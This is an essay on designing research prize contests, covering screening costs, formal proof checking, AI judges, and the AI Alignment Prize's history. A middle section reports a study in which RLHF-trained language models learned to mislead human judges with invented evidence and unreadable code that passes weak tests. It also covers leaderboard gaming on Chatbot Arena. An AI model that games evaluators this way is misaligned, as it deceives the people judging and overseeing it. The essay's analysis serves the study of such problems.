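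About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Once a computer has checked a complete proof, nobody needs to read it to know it is correct, but someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the manuscript.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how a Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short and natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement compiles, although no proof of it could. In a less subtle mismatch, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

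Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof. The statement for the 199-page manuscript is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function. But a reader checking the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. A sponsor can do this work once by publishing the formal statement when the contest opens. Each additional entry, whether from a person or a machine, then takes only computer time to check.

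The manuscripts without Lean code needed more care. OpenAI withdrew three of these within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

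Most human-judged objectives can't benefit from formal verification. Nobody knows how to write "this training method makes a model honest" as a theorem, so experts have to read the argument. Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. OpenAI largely avoided having to judge this by giving its model about 4,000 problems that were already open, and a contest can do the same by setting its problem in advance. Even so, OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the major results.

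### Moving the cost to entrants

A deposit discourages careless entries without any need to detect AI. Suppose that organisers charge $50, the cost of a 20-minute screening, and return it unless the screener finds the entry worthless. With a deposit D and a probability h of losing it, entering is worthwhile only if

p·V > c + h·D.

With a $50 deposit, the person with the $5 essay has a 95% chance of losing the deposit and now needs about one chance in 950 of winning to break even, up from one in 10,000. A serious entrant with a 5% chance of losing it would lose $2.50 on average. Many economics journals charge authors to submit, which may be one reason their submissions have grown less. But $50 is a lot of money for some students, and a sponsor who keeps the deposits has an incentive to call entries worthless. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove that incentive, but the sponsor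 then couldn't use them to pay the screeners.

Limits on entries per person are simpler but easier to evade. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around this by having different co-authors submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that month. The daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, which is a day shorter, and one month is too short to judge the policy. Prize organisers can at least check winners' identities before paying them, although an entrant could still have a friend submit for them.

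Organisers can also have entrants judge each other, as applicants to the ALMA telescope do. If each of 200 entrants reads five rival entries, the sponsor gets 1,000 readings without paying for them. Five readings with a reliability of 0.1 each have a combined reliability of 0.36, better than a single expert's full reading. But if a reading takes two hours, each entrant loses ten hours, and entrants can gain by marking down strong rivals. The temptation to do so is greater in a contest with one winner than at a telescope that accepts many proposals. BASALT's public leaderboard, which relied partly on entrants, also predicted the final ranking poorly. Entrants' scores therefore seem safer for choosing a generous shortlist than for choosing a winner.

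Staged prizes save time for both judges and entrants. Entrants first submit two pages, which experts can screen in 20 minutes, and only the best 30 write a full entry. If the sponsor pays each finalist $2,000, judging and payments cost $160,000 in total, less than having three experts read 200 full entries. Entrants who fail at the first stage have spent perhaps an afternoon, whereas losing entrants at InnoCentive reported spending an average of 33 hours. The method suits ideas that people can explain briefly, but it works less well for an experiment or a long proof, because experts may not be able to tell much from two pages about whether the details are right.

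### AI judges

Organisers might instead have AI do some of the reading. AAAI has tried this, adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had considered unusually good.

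Earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite are less consistent. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI-written reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. A contest also needs scores that pick out the best entries, and a perceptive review can still end in an inaccurate score.

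An AI judge can give the same entry different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of ICLR papers. The variation in any single run may still be small, since a model that departed from its usual score just 6% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers. Organisers can average several runs cheaply, but averaging won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

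Comparing an AI judge with one expert is a poor test, because the expert is unreliable too. If an expert's reliability is 0.3, a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only √0.3, or 0.55, with the expert's, and the two would prefer the same entry in about 68% of pairs. The correlation with the average of ten experts' scores would be 0.90. An organiser who wants to evaluate an AI judge should therefore use entries that many experts have already scored.

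King and Worthington list studies in which AI reviewers were too lenient, favoured famous authors or institutions, and failed to reward novelty. Leniency does little harm if it raises every score equally, and organisers can reduce favouritism by removing authors' names. A bias against novelty is worse, particularly when an AI screens entries for experts, because the experts will never see the unusual entries it rejects. Entrants can also manipulate an AI judge.

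Whether AI screening is worth these risks depends on the number of entries. With 200 entries, it can save at most the $10,000 that human screening costs. With 5,000, human screening would cost $250,000, and AI could cut the number people need to screen to 200. If people then spot-checked 60 of the 4,800 rejected entries and found nothing good, the rest could still include more than 200 good ones. A better test is to add entries that experts have already judged excellent and see whether the AI advances them, provided they weren't in the model's training data.

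Hiring human judges no longer guarantees human judgement. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference in scores or decisions between the two groups. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted using AI anyway. A sponsor who pays ten experts for independent opinions may get several that rely on the same model, in which case the formula for averaging judges would overstate the panel's reliability.

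AI seems most useful for finding specific errors that a person can then verify. Voss reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found more than 50 fabricated claims in ICLR submissions that several human reviewers had missed. Authors can also use AI to find errors before anyone else reads their work. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback that the conference does not use in reviewing. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond, but reviewers did not have to find the gaps that authors had already fixed.

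## Entrants who learn to please the judges

A larger panel can't correct a mistake that all its judges make, and entrants can learn to exploit it. Judges usually see only part of an entry, such as a few minutes of video, or an argument without the failed attempts that came before it. An entrant who improves that part will score better whether or not the rest improves. Overfitting to judges means improving whatever makes them approve without improving what they were meant to assess.

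### Quality and polish

Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of an entry's quality and its polish. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and judges make no random errors. Most entries have no polish, but one entrant in twenty has learned a trick, such as a confident tone, that adds 2 points to the score and nothing to the quality. The chance that an entry scores below s is then

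F(s) = 0.95·Φ(s) + 0.05·Φ(s − 2),

and the chance that someone who used the trick wins a contest with n entries is

0.05·n·∫ φ(s − 2)·F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ ds.

| Entries | Chance that a trick user wins | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if nobody used the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 1.86 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 58% | 2.71 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| 200 | 86% | 3.56 | 1.85 | 2.75 |

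With ten entries, there is a 60% chance that no entrant knows the trick. About ten entrants know it when there are 200, and an honest entrant has to be 2 points better than the best of them to win. Going from 10 to 200 entries raises the winning score by 1.70 but the winner's quality by only 0.56, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement is polish.

If every entrant learns the trick, it no longer affects the ranking but still takes up time. Suppose quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on substance, and polish with the square root of the hours spent on presentation. An entrant with H hours who spends x of them on substance maximises the sum, √x + √(H − x), by dividing the hours equally. Quality is then √½, or about 71%, of what it would have been if every hour had gone into substance. Judges can't see this loss by comparing entries, because every entrant has made the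 same choice.

### Training a model on approval

Researchers can study this directly in language models by training a model to win people's approval and then checking whether its answers are correct. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the NotYourRL team tried and dropped in BASALT. RLHF trains a model to give answers that a second model, the reward model, predicts people will like.

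Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried this on two tasks with known answers. The model either chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because judges in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests.

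They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
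|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the specific reward model, judges were wrong more often than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the judge's tests.

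These were small models, and the study's claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the study's code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The model being trained therefore could not learn which answer was right, and could improve only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened stories, it stayed close to chance.

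They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either. This is not a very good defence for a developer who could easily supply the story. But the flawed experiment may resemble a contest more closely than the corrected one does, because a judge who reads a proposal for training honest AI systems often has no way to find out whether it would work, and the entrant may not know either.

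The result for programs is better evidence that entrants can learn to satisfy a panel whose habits they know. The model was rewarded for passing simple checks and got better at passing them, including checks that judges invented later. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems but left the rest complete, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

### Chatbot Arena

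Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, is a permanent, publicly judged contest between language models. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the formula BASALT's organisers suggested for simulated judges. Companies publicise their models' rankings, so they have good reason to learn what voters like.

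*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under false names and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

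Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score 2.0 standard errors, or about 21 points, too high.

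Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

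New votes don't remove the gain if the versions really differ and the company keeps the one that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena sees choosing the preferred version as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That depends on whether the voters' favourite is also the best model for other purposes.

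Companies also receive the prompts that people send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, and that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, these two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively.

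LMArena replied that an AI system had judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so they provide little evidence about human votes. The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting, since practice at answering chat prompts wouldn't normally improve a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. The experiment does show that knowing what kind of prompt to expect is a large advantage, as it is in most exams.

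Better evidence about voters' tastes comes from the operators. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. It then added tone, emoji, length and formatting to the formula that predicts votes, roughly as

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + w·(style of A − style of B),

where w is the estimated effect of style. The difference a − b then measures how much voters prefer A to B apart from style. Under this adjustment, Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell. The adjustment could be unfair to some models, because a friendly tone may go together with better answers, and a clear layout is useful in itself.

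When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that belonged to a different, experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when LMArena tested the version people could download, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit".

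Both versions came from Meta at the same time, so most of the difference in rank must come from how Meta had tuned them for voters. Nobody measured whether the experimental version also gave more accurate answers, but it fell after the adjustment for style, which suggests that style accounted for at least part of its lead.

Arena has since closed some of these gaps. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 it has marked a secretly tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several versions in private, and Arena still shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a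 limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for every score to stay public.

In July 2026 Arena also introduced automatic rankings by reward models trained on millions of votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This makes judging cheaper, but Wen and colleagues trained their models to score well with this kind of judge. If companies can query the reward models without limit, they will be able to tune their own models to them without waiting for votes.

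### Entrants who vote

An entrant can also raise a score without pleasing anyone, if the contest lets the public vote or accepts any number of entries. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated such attacks on over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, including votes on pairs that didn't involve the model. Each type of attack could raise some model at least 15 places, and together they could raise one up to 45. Arena does not show the models' names, but the researchers could identify open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision.

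Extra entries can change the ranking even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose voters compare three entries and prefer B to A 60% of the time, A to C 70% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks entries by their average share of wins, so B leads A by 60% to 55%. If someone adds two more copies of C, A's average rises to 62.5% and B's stays at 60%, so A ranks first although voters' opinions haven't changed.

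The top rankings are especially easy to change because the leading models' scores are so close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change which models lead. Arena began filtering out voters with anomalous patterns in September 2025, and it limits repeated prompts. Organisers of a prize contest have simpler options because they can choose the judges and refuse near-copies of the same entry.

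### The Loebner Prize

Long before Chatbot Arena, the Loebner Prize rewarded the program that judges found most like a human in typed conversation. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, each program or hidden person discussed a single topic with ten judges. Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and five judges took it for a human. Judges could attribute its irrelevant remarks and changes of subject to whimsy. The program also imitated human typing errors, which made it seem more human without helping it understand anything. Three judges mistook one of the real people, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, in one case because she seemed to know too much.

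The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the contest encouraged tricks of this kind and did little for research. His criticism of the early contests was fair, because no program at the time could have held an open conversation for long. A developer who worked on real understanding would probably have lost to one who worked on evasion. Many other research problems also begin a contest at a stage where honest progress is too small for a judge to notice.

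### When the rules are at fault

BASALT's scripted winner built better houses than the other teams did, so it didn't fool anyone, but the organisers had hoped for a different kind of agent.

Organisers can tell this problem from overfitting by asking whether the judges would still approve of an entry if they knew everything about it. If they would not, as is surely true of the judges of Wen and colleagues' faulty programs, the entrant has exploited a weakness in the judging, and better checks will help. If the judges would still approve and only the organisers would object, the organisers have asked for the wrong thing, and better judges would choose the same winner with more confidence.

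Llama 4 involved both problems. Voters seem to have rewarded enthusiasm and formatting, which is a matter of taste, but Meta had also found a gap in the rules. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, nothing specifically forbade customised versions, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Arena could close that gap by adding a sentence to its policy, but it has no equally simple way to stop voters from favouring answers with emoji.

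### What the defences cost

Organisers can use fresh judges for the final round, so that entrants gain nothing from lucky scores in earlier rounds or from studying particular judges. If the contest already has a screening round, organisers only need to ensure that nobody serves on both panels, though this may be difficult in a field with a few dozen experts. Fresh judges with the same background will still fall for the same tricks, so it is better to choose some with different backgrounds. At WMT, for example, professional translators reversed some of the crowd workers' preferences.

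Hidden test cases work well where part of the entry can be tested. Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, judged in the programming task by the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, similarly held back some models for the final evaluation. But somebody has to write the hidden cases, and they lose value once entrants have seen them. An argument about whether a training method will remain safe in future systems may have no test cases.

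Organisers can also limit how much entrants learn between rounds. If Meta had been allowed three versions instead of 27, the expected gain from luck would have been about 9 points instead of 21. But honest entrants need feedback too. BASALT's teams had so little that they struggled to tell whether their agents were improving. A reasonable compromise is to tell entrants about specific faults, which they can fix, but keep their scores secret, because scores mostly help them learn what the judges like.

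Paid critics, who look for flaws before the judges decide, address the problem more directly. In the example with 200 entries, suppose critics expose the trick four times out of five and the judges then give it no credit. The chance that a trick user wins falls from 86% to 37%, and the winner's expected quality rises from 1.85 to 2.26. Critics need to examine only the entries that might win. Five hours on each of 30 finalists, at $150 an hour, would cost $22,500, a quarter of the final panel's cost in the earlier budget.

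Critics who earn a bounty for each flaw have a reason to report doubtful ones, and someone then has to check the reports, as curl's maintainers did until they gave up. Paying critics by the hour avoids this but gives them less reason to search hard. TopCoder rewarded successful challenges and penalised failed ones, which seems better than either, as long as people can agree whether a flaw is real. The ability to agree on this is also the main attraction of counterexample judging.

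There is little evidence that giving judges more time helps. Wen and colleagues' programming judges spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier model's, yet made more mistakes on the trained model's. But an 18-second difference is too small to show whether an extra hour would have helped. Groups of people without a time limit produced the correct answers to the story questions, so careful readers could evidently find them. Doubling the reading time of ten experts for 30 finalists would cost another $90,000. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that organisers should first make sure judges can see whatever they need to check a claim, such as code, data and failed experiments. This usually costs much less.

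The last option is to delay part of the award until other researchers have tried to use the work. It is much harder to please everyone who builds on a method for three years than to please a panel for two hours. Entrants bear most of the cost of the delay. To someone who discounts future money by 10% a year, $50,000 in three years is worth about $37,600 today, and a student with rent to pay may discount it much more heavily. Entrants also have to trust the sponsor to pay, so the sponsor should give the money to a third party at the start. Paying half at once and half later would keep some of the benefit without excluding people who can't afford to wait.

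## Who enters, and whether the prize changed what they did

Even a contest with careful judges and honest entrants may not produce counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the competition. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the entrants would otherwise have done. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, is a useful case because its organisers, winners and onlookers argued in public about whether it had produced such work.

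### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the prize, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded ARC, paid for it. Entrants could submit any technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment that they had recently published online, and a blog post was enough. The organisers planned to award $5,000 in the first round but liked the entries so much that they awarded $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*, 2018).

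| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (November to December 2017) | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 (January to April 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (to June 2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (July to December 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The numbers of entries and awards come from LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the results. The summary there gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

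The table understates the fall in entries, because the last round was open for almost three times as long as the first. Entries fell from about 20 a month to fewer than two, even though the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. Potential entrants could not have known that their odds were improving, because the organisers announced only a minimum sum and nobody knew how many rivals there would be.

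Three people received or shared 8 of the 17 awards: Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and Alexander Turner, then a student. Outsiders did best at the beginning, when two of the six winners in the first round and one of the five in the second had no affiliation with a research organisation.

The organisers closed the prize in January 2019 because participation had kept falling (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019, *Announcement*). In the discussion below the announcement, Slepnev added that the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that novelty had probably raised participation in the first two rounds. He thought ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. The prize mainly took up the organisers' time, and he had suggested stopping because he had no good ideas for making it grow and did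 not enjoy running a shrinking project.

### Did it pay for work that would have happened anyway?

The complaint began with the second round, whose first prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a detailed paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can go wrong. In the comments on the results announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), one reader saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that must have been in progress before the round opened. Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to reliably have money. He said that paying only for additional work would save him some money but would not achieve this, and that it would force every winner to argue that the prize had changed their plans, which nobody could check.

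Christiano's second point is strong, and the critic agreed that a formal rule would be a mistake. But Christiano's first point changes the purpose of the prize. If the aim is to support people who already do good work, a grant can do that without anyone having to risk their time.

Criticism broadened when the prize closed. One reader said they had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. A participant suggested that about 30 people had tried alignment research for the first time because of the prize, then given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. The participant had also felt discouraged in the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation.

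The organisers may have made this worse by publicising only the winners. They declined to list all the first-round entries because they thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the best ones. That aim was reasonable, but it meant a beginner could compare a draft with only the best six entries, not the other 34.

Others thought the organisers had given up too early. One commenter argued that any research prize will at first go to people who are already good at the research, because newcomers need time to notice that the money is reliable and then to learn enough to compete. That could easily take more than a year, so on this view a sponsor should commit to several years of prizes at the start. Another commenter wanted to try prizes large and regular enough for a productive researcher to live on, and expected entries to level off because each entrant's odds improve as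 others leave. Slepnev replied that fewer entries also make a prize less prestigious, which drives away more people. Four rounds in 14 months are too few to settle the disagreement.

Some of the best evidence comes from the winners. Kosoy wrote that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay on the "learning-theoretic" research agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that learn, or would have written it much later. She normally hesitated to publish anything without substantial theorems, but such a piece seemed suitable for the prize. Garrabrant's winning essay, a classification of the ways optimising a measure can defeat its purpose, had been 20% finished in his drafts for months. He doubted he would have completed it without the prize, which he also credited with getting him to start writing in public.

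The prize's effect on Turner is less clear. He was studying and working on computational molecule design when he wrote his first winning entry, on "whitelisting", which restricts an AI system to approved kinds of changes to its surroundings. He had spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it for a few months. He had developed the idea for an application to an alignment research centre and extended it for a statistics course, so the prize did not start him on the subject. Another commenter considered writing more in the hope of winning but never did.

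These accounts suggest that the prize was better at getting people to finish and publish ideas than at getting them to begin research. This can still be valuable. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* describes a later $50,000 contest for work on Kosoy's agenda, in which winners could also be offered a research job. However, the accounts come mostly from winners, who had reason to be grateful, and almost nothing is known about the people who entered once and disappeared.

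Slepnev came to agree with much of the criticism. He concluded that the money would do more good bringing new people into the field, and that beginners need mentors and gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest. Several commenters doubted that money could buy mentoring, because the few people qualified to do it were already mentoring or short of time. But one researcher in the discussion, evidently Kosoy, offered about four hours a week and didn't know how to find anyone to mentor. At least part of the shortage arose because willing mentors and beginners weren't being introduced to each other, which is easy to fix.

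Later contests offered larger prizes and attracted more people. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge received 197 entries and paid out $274,000. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions to a contest whose seven main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000. These figures suggest that interest in such contests had not run out, but the field had also grown in the meantime, and the figures don't show how much of the work was new.

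### A century of farm machinery

Stronger evidence that prizes cause new work comes from outside AI. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the yearly contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools and won 1,986 awards. The society announced its prizes a year ahead, and its judges and engineers tested many of the machines on working farms. Non-members paid an entry fee, which the society refunded if the machine was new, whether or not it worked.

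A society tends to offer prizes in fields where inventors are already busy, so a simple comparison would credit the prizes with inventions that were coming anyway. Brunt and colleagues therefore concentrated on 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a timetable it had fixed in 1855. Without the prizes, invention would be unlikely to follow this timetable.

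In those years, each additional medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in the same category of machinery, and a gold medal with 12 to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues followed the 454 people who entered at least twice to see whether inventors had just moved from one type of machine to another. Only 95 changed category, and the prizes on offer did not make a change significantly more likely. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered, perhaps because the prizes showed which problems farmers cared about.

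The result is encouraging but uncertain. Over the whole century the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. The society offered only 16 gold medals in all, so the estimate for these 17 years must be based on only a few. The timetable determined which machines were due for a prize but apparently not whether the prize would be a gold medal, so the society could have saved its medals for promising fields. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may have delayed a machine until its category was due for a prize, or patented one only because they were about to show it in public.

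The greater effect of medals fits what some alignment researchers said about themselves. Everitt wrote after his win that the recognition mattered more than the money. An amateur who started working on alignment after the first round was also confident that money was not the reason. The prize had seemed to show that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. But the agricultural society had a reputation that a new alignment prize lacks. Its medals helped manufacturers sell machines, and its average cash prize was only about a third of the price of one machine.

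Prizes that exclude other rewards can discourage strong entrants. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused prizes to patented inventions, and inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored the prize. One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize proposed deducting any salary or grant that a winner had already received for the work. This would direct more of the money to people without funding, but it would probably also discourage the researchers most likely to produce a good entry.

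### How strong rivals and feedback affect effort

In the Tullock model, each additional rival makes everyone try a little less. The economist Daniel Gross found a more complicated pattern in contests for company logos, where the client's taste decides the winner. Designers can submit as often as they like, and the client rates their designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers can see how many designs have received each rating, but not which of their rivals' designs received them.

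*Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied 122 contests with an average of 33 designers and a prize of $250. Gross used software to measure how much each new design resembled the designer's earlier ones. Clients rate designs at unpredictable times, so he could compare designers who knew they had a five-star rival with designers who had one but didn't know it yet.

Designers who had a five-star design tended to submit small variations on it when no rival had one. They were most likely to stay in the contest and try something original when exactly one rival had a five-star design, with an estimated chance of 52%. With three or more such rivals, the chance that they would stop submitting approached 70%. A beginner who compares a first essay with the work of full-time researchers is in a worse position than these designers, all of whom had already received the top rating.

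Feedback helps entrants improve, but it also leads some to quit because they learn they are unlikely to win. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) measured both effects in 4,294 logo contests. Among designers whose first design received one star, 51% of those who saw the rating before submitting a second design did better with it, compared with 26% of those who had not seen the rating. For designers whose first design received four stars, the figures were 11% and 6%. Designers with low ratings were also more likely to drop out, and even good designers left when they could see that they had almost no chance of winning.

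Gross then simulated the contests under different rules. Rating every design reduced total submissions but produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as rating none. Showing designers only their own ratings did better still, because they could improve without learning how strong the competition was. The exact multiples depend on his model of how designers learn, but the direction is plausible. *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, a set of field experiments in six logo contests, even found that informative feedback was associated with more participation.

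The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize gave private feedback by email, and Slepnev wrote to several first-round entrants who asked for it. But the organisers warned that they might not be able to keep this up if many people entered. A logo takes a few hours to design and seconds to rate, but useful comments on an alignment proposal can take an expert most of an afternoon. If organisers can comment on only some entries, Gross's figures suggest starting with the weaker ones that show promise, because their authors have the most to gain.

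### One large prize or many small ones

How a sponsor divides the money also affects who enters. Suppose five experienced researchers and 35 beginners compete for $10,000, and an experienced researcher is ten times as likely as a beginner to win any given prize. With a single prize, a beginner's chance of winning is 1 in 85. If the sponsor instead offers ten prizes of $1,000, with at most one per person, more of the money goes to beginners.

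| Division of $10,000 | Expected payment, experienced researcher | Expected payment, beginner |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of $10,000 | $1,176 | $118 |
| Ten prizes of $1,000 | about $840 | about $165 |
| $250 for everyone | $250 | $250 |

Offering ten prizes raises a beginner's expected payment by only about 40%, because the experienced researchers usually win four of them. Equal payments help beginners most, but they remove any financial reason to do good work. They are also riskier now that an AI-written essay costs a few dollars.

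Brunt and colleagues found that the number of agricultural prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number of cash prizes was associated with 23% more entrants, while a higher average value was associated with slightly fewer. *AI safety prizes* suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, awarded if a diverse panel of researchers agrees that someone has done it. The agricultural prizes were far too small to show what such a large prize would do, but a beginner could reasonably ignore it.

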